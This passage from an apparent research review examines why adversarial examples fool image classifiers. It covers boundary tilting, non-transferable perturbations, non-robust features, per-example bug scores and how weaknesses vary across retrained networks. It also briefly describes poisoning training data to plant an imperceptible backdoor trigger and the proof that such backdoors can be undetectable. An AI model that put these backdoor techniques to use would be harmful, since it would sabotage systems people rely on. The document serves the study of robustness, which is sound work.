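Tanay and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The outermost pixels of MNIST images are always blank, which provides the flat direction. The researchers built five versions of the classifier, with $k$ between 0 and 100. All five had an error rate of 2.0%, but the perturbation needed to make the classifier label a 3 as a 7 shrank as $k$ rose.

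Photographs rarely have a direction along which they don't vary at all, but a direction of low variance works nearly as well for an attacker. The added term $k(u \cdot x)$ stays small on natural images because they hardly differ along $u$, while an attacker can move an image along $u$ as far as the budget allows. The idea originated in Tanay and Griffin (2016), *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, which calculated how much accuracy a classifier loses when its boundary is tilted, assuming normally distributed data. If the variance along $u$ is a millionth of the variance across it, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the predictions.

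The same idea works on a nonlinear network. Tanay and colleagues trained a four-layer network on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and edited its first layer so that 32 low-variance directions of the image strongly affected the layer's output. Test accuracy was 92.0% before and after the edit, but the median $\ell_2$ perturbation over 1,000 test images fell from 1.5 to 0.067, a factor of about 22. The attack continued until the network was 95% confident in the wrong class, so both figures overstate the distance to the decision boundary. That can hardly explain such a large drop, though.

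The poisoning experiment in the same paper shows that training can produce a similar weakness without anyone editing the weights by hand. Altering about one training example in a thousand was enough to make a high-accuracy CIFAR-10 network react to a pattern too faint for people to see. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved the stronger result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can have an adversarial example for every input even though no efficient test can distinguish that classifier from a robust one.

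So accuracy on natural data does not determine how far inputs are from the decision boundary. It is less clear whether it determines how they rank by distance. Tanay and Griffin show that when the data do not vary at all along some direction, tilting the boundary along it multiplies every distance by the same factor. The model becomes weaker overall, but the inputs that were easiest to attack remain the easiest.

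Low-variance directions are different, because $u \cdot x$ is then small but not the same for every input. Suppose the third coordinate is −0.05 for input b and 0.1 for input d, and tilt model 1 by the same amount in opposite directions:

| Input | Original distance | Distance with k = 12 | Distance with k = −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = (2, −1, −0.05) | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| d = (0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

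All three models give both inputs the same label. With $k = 12$, b is the weaker input, and with $k = -12$, d is. The view needs this version of the existence argument because it concerns which inputs are weak, not just how weak the model is.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for model-specific weaknesses in untampered networks. He was replying to Ilyas and colleagues' argument that adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that do predict the label. For example, an ordinary attack that tries to get an image of a dog classified as a plane may make the image slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. This change would mislead other networks too. Nakkiran wanted perturbations that did not use such patterns.

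He trained one network on CIFAR-10 as the target $f$ and ten more, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, with the same architecture but fresh random starts. For an image with true label $y$ and a chosen wrong label $t$, his attack searches within the budget for an $x'$ that minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The first term moves the target network towards the chosen wrong label. The second penalises any change that lowers the other ten networks' confidence in the right label. He then tested the altered inputs on a newly trained network not used in the attack, and counted a transfer only if this network also gave the chosen wrong label.

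| Attack | Fools the target network | Transfers to a new copy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% |

He used Ilyas and colleagues' test to find out whether these perturbations contain any information about the true classes. The test perturbs every training image towards the next class in the list and relabels it as that class, so to a person the whole training set looks mislabelled. A new network is trained on these images and then evaluated on unaltered images with correct labels. If it does better than the 10% expected from guessing, it must have learned something true from the perturbations, because the visible content of the training images, paired with the new labels, would teach it the wrong answers.

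With ordinary PGD perturbations, the new network scored 23.7% in the $\ell_\infty$ version and 33.2% in the $\ell_2$ version, but with Nakkiran's it scored only 2.5% and 2.8%. When he scored the network trained with his perturbations against labels shifted by one class, it was right 75.9% and 70.8% of the time, so it had learned the visible content instead.

A score below 10% is a little hard to interpret, because a network that learns the shifted labels well will get the true ones wrong even if it learned something from the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues, whose 2026 measure of adversarial bugs builds on this experiment, repeated it with wrong labels chosen at random, so that the visible content did not predict the label. Training on ordinary perturbations then gave 62.0% accuracy on the normal test, and training on the non-transferable ones gave 11.3%, barely above guessing. They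 also found that small random crops, rotations and colour changes returned about 86% of the images with non-transferable perturbations to their correct label on the attacked network, against under 5% of images with ordinary perturbations.

Nakkiran constructed an artificial dataset whose images have no weakness to exploit. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier resists $\ell_\infty$ attacks up to 0.9. A standard network trained on 10,000 such images was also robust after a single pass through the data. But once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, it failed on almost every test image at a budget of 0.01. The later training bent the decision boundary around the mislabelled images, which brought it close to nearly all the others.

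Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results in their published reply, saying they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a predictive pattern. They took the finding that models learn nothing from non-transferable perturbations as further evidence that transfer and predictive patterns are linked.

### From what can happen to what training does

The constructions show that accuracy alone does not make a classifier weak on certain inputs, except where the classes themselves are too close together. It does not follow that ordinary training gives each model its own unrelated set of weak inputs, because the experimenters chose the tilt in the tilting experiments, and Nakkiran's attack searched specifically for changes that other networks resist. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks on the best decision tree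 transfer poorly to other trees of nearly equal accuracy, but the researchers had picked those trees to be diverse.

Some of the evidence on ordinary training counts against this view. Nakkiran's PGD attacks, whose objective neither rewarded nor penalised transfer, produced the same wrong label on a new copy of the model 52% to 82% of the time. The copies began from different random weights, so leftovers from the random start cannot explain that much agreement. Common training settings also shrink those leftovers. In the setting that Melamed and colleagues analysed, a penalty on large weights multiplies the unused part of each weight vector by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, about 2% of it would remain after 78,000 steps.

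We also can't tell from the non-transferable attack which images are weak, because it succeeded on about 99% of them. To find out, we would have to compare the minimal perturbations of the same images across networks.

If this view is right, that comparison should show little overlap between the inputs that are weak in different models. An image's rank by minimal perturbation in one model should correlate only weakly with its rank in another. Suppose each of four models fails on 20% of the images at some budget. If their weaknesses are unrelated, only about 0.16% of the images will be universally attackable, compared with 20% if all four fail on the same images. The budget has to be small enough for most images to survive, because at 8/255 ordinary networks fail on nearly every image, and their failures would overlap whatever the cause.

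Retraining the same network from different seeds, as Katzir and Elovici did, is the best test of this view because the copies differ only in the randomness of training. In a small check of this kind, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports training MNIST networks from five seeds and measuring the length of adversarial perturbations for the same images in each. The lengths varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed, which is evidence against the view. However, that comparison rests on setting two groups of plots side by side, and networks may well agree more on handwritten digits than on photographs.

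## The view that models share weaknesses because they learn from the same data

In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary attacks on one network often produced the same wrong label on a retrained copy. Chance weaknesses from each training run can't easily explain that much agreement, and known images of different classes are too far apart to make it unavoidable. A third view is that the agreement comes from the training data. Networks trained on similar images learn similar patterns, some of which are easy to disturb. An image that depends on such a pattern for its correct label is weak for every network that learned the pattern, but it may be strong for a network that learned different ones.

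### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

The view goes back to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry the animal in a picture is. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

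It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst change that the perturbation budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in S} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct class, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so a classifier will rely on a non-robust feature as readily as on a tail or a pair of ears.

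A made-up example with two coordinates shows how the training data could make particular inputs easy to attack. The first coordinate averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is the better predictor, because its sign gives the right class for 97.7% of inputs, compared with 84.1% for the first. But it is non-robust, because an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.15 can move its average from 0.1 to −0.05. The same change only lowers the first coordinate's average from 1 to 0.85.

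For normally distributed data like these, the best classifier weights each coordinate by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. Any training run that fits a large sample well will end up near that ratio, whatever its random start. Compare this classifier with one that uses only the first coordinate, on two inputs from the positive class:

| Input | Distance to boundary, weights (1, 40) | Distance to boundary, weights (1, 0) |
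|---|---|---|
| g = (2, 0.02) | 0.07 | 2.0 |
| h = (0.2, 0.15) | 0.15 | 0.2 |

Both classifiers label both inputs correctly. For the first classifier, g is the weaker input, because that classifier depends almost entirely on the second coordinate, where g is barely positive. For the second classifier, h is weaker. The weakness of g therefore affects the models that learned to use the second coordinate, and is neither inherent in g nor an accident of one training run.

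In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gives the example of two linear classifiers trained on different subsets of images of handwritten 3s and 7s. The classifiers learn similar weights and therefore have similar adversarial examples.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Large networks have too many weights to compare one by one, so Ilyas and colleagues devised the relabelling experiment that Nakkiran later reused. It tests whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict the label. They trained a new network only on perturbed images, each labelled with the wrong class that the perturbation was meant to produce. They chose the wrong classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, with the rule assigning each class to a different one. The table gives the new network's accuracy on unaltered images with correct labels.

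| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%, so in both versions the new network seems to have learned the real classes from the perturbations.

In the random version, a perturbation towards "cat" might add a trace of something robustly cat-like, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Goh which found that a network can get a little accuracy from such traces. The fixed-rule result is harder to explain this way, because there the robust features count against the right answer. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the fixed-rule version on CIFAR-10, they got 33.4% accuracy, about ten points below the original but still far above chance.

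This result suggests why adversarial examples transfer between models. If two networks have learned the same non-robust feature, a perturbation that reverses it will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the fixed-rule images, which they had made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The architectures that learned most from those images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after normal training. Shared features would explain this correlation, though it is based on only five architectures.

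The experiment shows that the perturbations as a group contain useful patterns, but not how much any single perturbation depends on those patterns. Nakkiran had already built perturbations that barely depend on them.

### Scoring a single perturbation

Crawford and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this for each adversarial example. Their idea is that a pattern in the data should affect every network trained on that data, while a blind spot of one network should not. For each network under attack, they averaged the class probabilities of its four retrained copies. Call this average $\tilde{f}$. For a source image $x$ with label $y$ and an adversarial example $x'$ that the attacked network labels $t$, the score is

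$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde{f}(x) \,\|\, \tilde{f}(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}.$$

The numerator is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is zero when they are identical. The denominator is the average of the same distance over pairs of unaltered images, one from class $y$ and one from class $t$. Dividing by it corrects for differences in confidence between networks. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changed the ensemble's output as much as swapping the image for a real image from class $t$ would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation hardly changed the output, and Crawford and colleagues then call the adversarial example a bug of the attacked network.

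Suppose the ensemble is 99% sure that an image shows a cat and gives the other 1% to "dog", and the typical distance between cats and dogs is 0.9 (with logarithms to base 2). A perturbation that lowers the 99% to 97% scores about 0.07, and one that lowers it to 70% scores about 0.42, even though the ensemble still answers "cat". Crawford and colleagues report the share of adversarial examples below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, so even their loosest cut-off is strict.

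Crawford and colleagues checked the idea with random changes to the images. The networks had trained on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured pictures, so anything they learned from the data should survive such changes. Ordinary adversarial examples at a budget of 16/255 kept their target label in 95.1% of cases. Perturbations made with Nakkiran's method, which the ensemble ignores, kept it in only 3.9%, and 85.7% returned to the label of the source image. However, this compares two extremes. The researchers did not run the test on the low-scoring examples that ordinary attacks produce at small budgets, and those examples make up the results below.

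The table gives their CIFAR-10 figures for a network trained normally and one trained adversarially at 8/255. "Correct under attack" is the network's accuracy on attacked test images, and "bugs" is the share of successful adversarial examples that score below 0.10.

| Budget | Ordinary: correct under attack | Ordinary: bugs | Adversarially trained: correct under attack | Adversarially trained: bugs |
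|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

On the ordinary network, most attacks that succeed at the smallest budget are bugs, but almost none are by 8/255. Changing the cut-off changes the share of bugs but not the downward trend. With a cut-off of 0.01, the share is 23.1% at 1/255, 14.3% at 3/255 and 0.3% at 5/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than a data feature does, and that gradient-based attacks tend to exploit data features once the budget is large enough. The pattern was similar on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where the share of bugs fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

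Adversarial training moves the whole pattern to larger perturbation budgets, and Crawford and colleagues infer that it protects against both kinds of attack. At 8/255, bugs account for 36.6% of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network and 0.2% on the ordinary one. This is consistent with their inference, because successful attacks are much rarer on the adversarially trained network, and an attack on the ordinary network at 8/255 can nearly always reach a data feature instead of a bug. The score describes only the perturbation that the attack found, so it can't be used to count a network's bugs.

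The best evidence that the two kinds have different causes comes from a third training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network so that small changes to its weights don't raise the loss much. At 3/255, SAM cut the share of bugs on CIFAR-10 from 39.6% to 16.2%. To see whether it also made the learned features more robust, Crawford and colleagues computed attack gradients from the ensemble alone and recorded the smallest perturbation that fooled the network of interest. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this perturbation averaged 0.013 with ordinary training, 0.013 with SAM and 0.051 with adversarial training. So SAM removed many of the bugs but did not change the distance to the shared features.

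All of this assumes that four retrained copies can represent the patterns in the data. The copies have the same architecture, training images and random augmentations as the attacked network, so a quirk that such networks always acquire would be mistaken for a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues expect the assumption to fail where results differ a lot between training runs. They also say that the two kinds of adversarial example probably lie on a continuum, and that even a perturbation designed as a pure bug may contain traces of real features.

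### One image can admit both kinds

The score classifies perturbations, and the published figures show that, for this network, its labels cannot sort the images into those with a shared weakness and those with an accidental one. At 3/255, the attack succeeded on nearly every test image, and about 40% of the successful examples were bugs. At 8/255, it again succeeded on nearly every image, but almost none of the examples were bugs. More than a third of the images must therefore have produced a bug at the smaller budget and a feature-based example at the larger one. The smaller perturbation is also allowed at 8/255, so at that budget these images have both kinds of adversarial example.

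At 16/255 the overlap is nearly complete. Ordinary attacks reached the chosen label on 100% of the images and the non-transferable ones on 98.1%.

Measuring two distances for each image, to the nearest perturbation that uses shared features and to the nearest bug, would be more informative. The size of the minimal perturbation is roughly the smaller of the two. If bugs are often nearer, as the results at 1/255 suggest, an image's minimal perturbation on an ordinary network may often depend on that network's own bugs, even though the image also has a shared weakness slightly farther away. The sets of images that fail on two networks could then differ at a tiny budget and match more closely at a somewhat larger one.

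Crawford and colleagues came close to measuring the first distance with their ensemble attack. The distance they measured varied a good deal between images, with an average of 0.013 and a spread of 0.006 on the ordinary network. But they published only averages and spreads, so we don't know whether images with short distances on one network also had short distances on another.

### Where agreement should weaken

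If two networks have similar weak inputs because they learned similar patterns, those inputs should overlap less as the networks' training has less in common. The overlap should be greatest between retrained copies of the same network. It should be somewhat smaller between different architectures trained on the same images, depending on how similar their learned patterns are, and smaller still for networks trained on altered images or for a different purpose. A weakness that belonged to the input alone would persist through all these changes, while one that came from the random start would already differ between retrained copies.

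The existing tests mostly concern transfer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, altered the training images of the surrogate and attacked normally trained CIFAR-10 networks with the results. Mixup blends pairs of training images together with their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. At 8/255, the success rate against a ResNet-50 target was:

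| Surrogate's training | Transfer success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% |
| Mixup, mild | 57.1% |
| Mixup, strong | 31.3% |
| CutMix, mild | 46.4% |
| CutMix, strong | 19.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% |

Poor accuracy is not the reason for the drop, because Zhang and colleagues found that the augmentations that gave the most accurate surrogates gave the worst transfer. They also measured agreement more directly, with the cosine similarity between the two networks' loss gradients,

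$$\frac{\nabla_x \ell_F \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F\| \, \|\nabla_x \ell_G\|},$$

which is 1 when the same small change raises the error of both networks fastest. Every augmentation they tried lowered it, and stronger versions generally lowered it more. This fits the prediction well.

The last row of the table shows that adversarial training made the surrogate's attacks transfer better, which seems to contradict the view, since adversarial training changes the training images too. Zhang and colleagues found that the surrogate's gradients did become less similar to the target's, as the view implies, but also became smoother, changing less from one point to the next. They think this smoothness helps a perturbation work on other networks, and that it outweighs the lost similarity when the training budget is small. With large training budgets, transfer gets worse again.

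*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds the same rise and fall but explains the rise differently, by supposing that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) adds that attacks made on slightly robust networks transfer through many features at once, so they depend less on a few fragile features that another network may lack. Under any of these explanations, good transfer from a surrogate does not by itself mean that the surrogate and the target have the same weak inputs.

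A change in what the network is trained to do seems to matter even more. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn without them: matching altered versions of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They built one set of CIFAR-10 images containing only the non-robust features of a network trained on labels, and another containing only the robust features of an adversarially trained network. They trained a network with each method on each set, then used a linear classifier on top to predict the class. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones.

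Their transfer results support the same conclusion. Adversarial examples transferred easily between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained with different learning methods, even when both were ResNet-50s.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts and not really useful. That seems stronger than their results support, since a pattern can predict labels and still help little in filling in a missing patch. But the results do correct the simple version of the view, in which the data alone determine the shared weaknesses. The training method also affects which of the many patterns in the data a network uses.

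A second result supports this correction. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set restricted to the features of an adversarially trained network, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, that classifier was right on 42.2% of attacked images at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. The adversarially trained original was right on 61.6% at 8/255. About 90% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored above 0.10, so bugs can't explain most of the gap. Crawford and colleagues think ordinary training again found non-robust features in images meant to contain none.

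Two models trained for the same task do not always share adversarial examples. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

None of these experiments ranked the same images by minimal perturbation across the different kinds of training, and transfer could fall sharply while that ranking stayed much the same. A test of the prediction for inputs would check whether the rank correlation is high between retrained copies of a network and lower between, say, an ordinary network and a CutMix or contrastive network trained on the same photographs.

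## How much an input's weakness changes when the same network is retrained

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, ran a large experiment with retrained copies of the same network. They asked whether an attacker who knows everything about a target network except its weights can predict if a particular adversarial example will fool it. They had in mind attackers for whom failure has serious consequences. For example, someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system could practise on a surrogate model, but would not risk a 20% chance of detection.

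### One hundred perturbations and one hundred targets

In the first experiment, Katzir and Elovici trained 101 convolutional networks on MNIST, using one as the surrogate and the other 100 as targets. The networks had the same architecture, training algorithm and data, and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images and tried every example on every target. In the second experiment, they did the same on CIFAR-10 with 100 source images and 101 instances of VGG-19, a 19-layer image network.

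They made the examples with a version of the HopSkipJump attack. It starts from the source image and a second image of another class, and finds the point between them where the surrogate's prediction changes. It then moves along the decision boundary towards the source image, using the boundary's slope at each step. Several runs on one source image can produce different adversarial examples, all very close to the surrogate's boundary.

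For each adversarial example, Katzir and Elovici computed a transfer rate, the share of the 100 targets that it fooled. Transfer is untargeted if the target changes its prediction to any other class, and targeted if it changes to the same wrong class that the surrogate predicted.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean transfer rate, untargeted | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Mean transfer rate, targeted | 0.02 | 0.23 |
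| Standard deviation within one source image, averaged over images | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation over all adversarial examples | 0.18 | 0.45 |

These transfer rates are lower than those Nakkiran reported for ordinary attacks, which produced the same wrong label on a retrained copy at least 52% of the time. The main reason is probably that Nakkiran's attacks could use the whole perturbation budget to push an image well past the boundary, while HopSkipJump stops almost as soon as the image crosses it.

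Adversarial examples that fooled every target model were extremely rare on both datasets. On MNIST, very few source images had an average untargeted transfer rate of 0.8 or more, and most had a low or negligible rate. Katzir and Elovici concluded that it is practically impossible to predict whether a given adversarial example will transfer to a target model without knowing that model's weights.

### How much of the spread lies between images

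In the same data, the transfer rates of adversarial examples made from one image are much more alike than those of examples made from different images. Katzir and Elovici computed the standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of each source image's 100 transfer rates, then averaged it over all source images. They also computed the standard deviation of the transfer rates of all the adversarial examples pooled together. On MNIST, they say that both figures are for untargeted transfer. On CIFAR-10 they don't say, but the 0.45 can only be untargeted, because rates between 0 and 1 with the targeted mean of 0.23 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.42.

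Variances add up where standard deviations do not. With $\bar r_p$ for the average transfer rate of source image $p$,

$$\sigma_{\text{all}}^2 = \text{average of } \sigma_p^2 + \text{variance of } \bar r_p.$$

Katzir and Elovici do not give the shares of variance within and between images, so the shares here are rough calculations from the published figures. On MNIST, the variance within images is about $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ out of a total of $0.18^2 = 0.0324$, or 1%, leaving 99% between images. On CIFAR-10, the variance within images is about 0.036 out of 0.2025, or 18%, leaving 82% between images.

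Both shares between images are upper limits, because the calculation uses the square of the average standard deviation, which is never more than the average variance. If transfer rates varied a lot for a few images and not at all for the rest, the variance within images would be larger than this calculation suggests. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so the average variance is at most half the average standard deviation. Differences between source images therefore account for at least 69% of the variance in transfer rates on MNIST and at least 53% on CIFAR-10.

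Transfer rates may vary little within an image because the adversarial examples made from it are nearly identical. HopSkipJump searches for the nearest point on the boundary, so many of the 100 runs on an image may have ended in nearly the same place. Katzir and Elovici call the examples independent but don't report how much they differ.

### Single outcomes and averages

Katzir and Elovici's conclusion is about one adversarial example and one target, while the variance shares describe averages over 100 targets. Suppose every example made from one image fools half of the targets, and every example made from another fools 2% of them. All the variation in transfer rates is then between the two images, but an attacker who knows the first image's 50% rate still cannot be certain whether an example made from it will fool a particular target.

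We can estimate how much of this uncertainty remains by treating each single outcome as a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. With a mean of 0.08, the outcomes on MNIST have a variance of $0.08 \times 0.92 = 0.0736$. The variance of the transfer rates accounts for 0.0324 of this, and the rest comes from targets that respond differently to the same example. The same arithmetic for both datasets gives:

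| Source of variation in single outcomes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Different source images | up to 43% | up to 72% |
| Different perturbations of one image | at least 1% | at least 16% |
| Different targets for the same perturbation | 56% | 12% |

On MNIST, the source image matters far more than which of its perturbations is used, but more than half of the variation in the outcomes of individual attacks depends on which retrained copy of the network is attacked.

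The CIFAR-10 figures fit the claim of unpredictability less well. If the printed standard deviation of 0.45 is right, it is close to 0.48, the largest possible value for a mean of 0.36. In that case, most examples fooled either nearly all of the targets or nearly none, and two targets chosen at random would disagree on only about 6% of the examples. An attacker who knew an example's transfer rate could usually predict whether it would fool a given target. An attacker with one surrogate doesn't know that rate, but someone with the training data could estimate it by training more copies.

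### The surrogate's part in the result

Some of the variation in transfer rate between source images may reflect where this one surrogate happened to be strong, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that the image is weak. HopSkipJump stops at the surrogate's boundary, so the perturbation is longer for images on which the surrogate is stronger. Suppose that, in the direction of the attack, the targets' boundaries lie at distances spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6. The perturbation fools three-quarters of the targets if the surrogate's boundary lies at 0.5, but only one in eight if it lies at 0.25, even though the image is equally weak for the targets in both cases.

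In the third experiment, Katzir and Elovici trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, using two as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. They used each surrogate to make adversarial examples from the same 100 source images with the same attack settings, then checked whether each matching pair had the same result on the targets.

| | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over all examples | 82% | 80% |
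| Agreement without examples that fooled no target | 14% | 27% |

The high agreement in the first row comes mostly from comparisons in which neither surrogate's example fooled any target. The researchers must have removed about 73% of all comparisons for this reason for the untargeted figures to drop from 80% to 27%. That leaves about 20 percentage points of disagreement and 7 of agreement.

An agreement of 27% is surprisingly low. If two surrogates' examples had the same transfer rate but fooled unrelated sets of targets, they would still agree at least half the time, since they would often fail together. Agreement can fall well below half only if the transfer rates differ, with one surrogate's example fooling many targets and the other's fooling few. Taken at face value, this means that an image's high transfer rate often depended on the surrogate as well as the image, and did not carry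 over to another surrogate. This weakens the case that the variation between images reflects differences in their vulnerability.

The 27% figure is in some doubt because Katzir and Elovici may also have left out the individual targets that neither example fooled. If so, 27% is the share of targets fooled by both examples among those fooled by at least one, and a low value would be less informative. The second and third experiments, both on CIFAR-10, also don't match very well. The third removed 73% of comparisons as failures, so its mean untargeted transfer can't have been above about 27%, compared with 36% in the second. The third used a new random sample of source images, which could explain part of the difference.

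A better test for inputs would average each image's transfer rates separately for each of the two surrogates, then correlate the two sets of averages across images. Katzir and Elovici show the rates as coloured grids and point to noticeable differences, but they don't report this correlation.

### Random forests as targets

In their fourth experiment, Katzir and Elovici used MNIST again and assumed that the attacker knows the training data but not the type of model. They made adversarial examples on a convolutional network, as before, and tested them on 100 random forests. A random forest is a group of decision trees that vote on the class. Each tree is grown partly at random, so the forests differ slightly from one another.

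The examples fooled the forests far more often than they had fooled the networks, with a mean transfer rate of 0.74 against 0.08. In terms of the two-way analysis, most of that difference is a model effect, meaning that the forests are weaker targets. The standard deviation was 0.13 within source images and 0.37 overall. By the same arithmetic, differences between images account for 53% to 88% of the spread.

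The correlation between an example's transfer rate on the networks and its rate on the forests was 0.24. Katzir and Elovici describe the two rates as practically independent and infer that transfer to one set of targets can't predict transfer to another.

That inference seems too strong, because two rates with these averages and spreads cannot correlate highly. An example's success rate against the forests can't exceed 1, so the covariance between the two rates is at most $0.08 \times (1 - 0.74)$, or about 0.021. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.18 and 0.37, gives a maximum correlation of about 0.31. If all the published figures are for untargeted transfer, the observed 0.24 is more than three-quarters of that maximum. It also implies that, averaged over successful attacks on networks, the example used fooled about 94% of the forests, compared with 74% overall. So an example that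 fools many networks is likely to fool most forests too, but most examples that fool the forests fail on nearly every network.

### Decision boundaries between training images

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) later compared the decision boundaries of retrained copies, without attacking them, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* They had each network label 2,500 points on the plane through three randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images, where each point is a blend of the three. They did this for 500 such sets of three. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that two networks label the same way. The table gives the average score for copies of the same network trained from different random starts, using two common training algorithms (Adam and SGD) and SGD with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

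| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% |

The decision boundaries of the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, which are not convolutional networks, change more when the networks are retrained. These two networks were also less accurate. When trained with SGD, they scored about 75% and 82% on the test images, compared with 95% and 93% for the other two. Networks that make more mistakes can differ on more inputs from one training run to the next, so architecture may not be the only reason for the larger changes.

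SAM raised the score for all four networks, but barely for the vision transformer. Crawford and colleagues had found that SAM removes many adversarial bugs while leaving the distance to shared features unchanged. The two results are consistent, because a network with fewer weaknesses of its own should be more similar to its retrained copies.

Among the convolutional networks, wider ones also tended to be more reproducible, and the widest had the highest score. Somepalli and colleagues then varied the width of a ResNet-18 and gave 20% of the training images wrong labels. Reproducibility was high for very narrow and very wide networks, but it broke down for networks only just large enough to fit the training set. At that width, the regions for each class split into many small fragments, which differed between random starts. In wider networks the fragments merged again, and even the mislabelled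 images moved farther from the boundary. The role of chance therefore depends on the size of the network and on how clean the labels are.

Crawford and colleagues treat four retrained copies as a stand-in for the patterns in the data, and they justify this by citing the high similarity of convolutional networks' boundaries across random seeds. These similarity scores support the choice only indirectly, because Somepalli and colleagues chose to measure them on planes between real images, where training shapes the boundary most, rather than in the directions where attacks find it closest. CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie many times farther apart than the length of a typical adversarial perturbation. Two networks can therefore label almost the whole plane identically and still have their nearest boundaries at different distances from the same image, in directions outside the plane.

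### Measuring each retrained network separately

Few studies attack or certify the same images on every retrained copy of a network, and most that do report results only for whole networks or for the weakest inputs.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST from different seeds, stopping each when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then used a verifier to try to certify 100 test images at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.007. The verifier succeeded on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds, while accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. The verifier had five minutes per case, so these figures reflect both the networks' weakness and the difficulty of verifying them.

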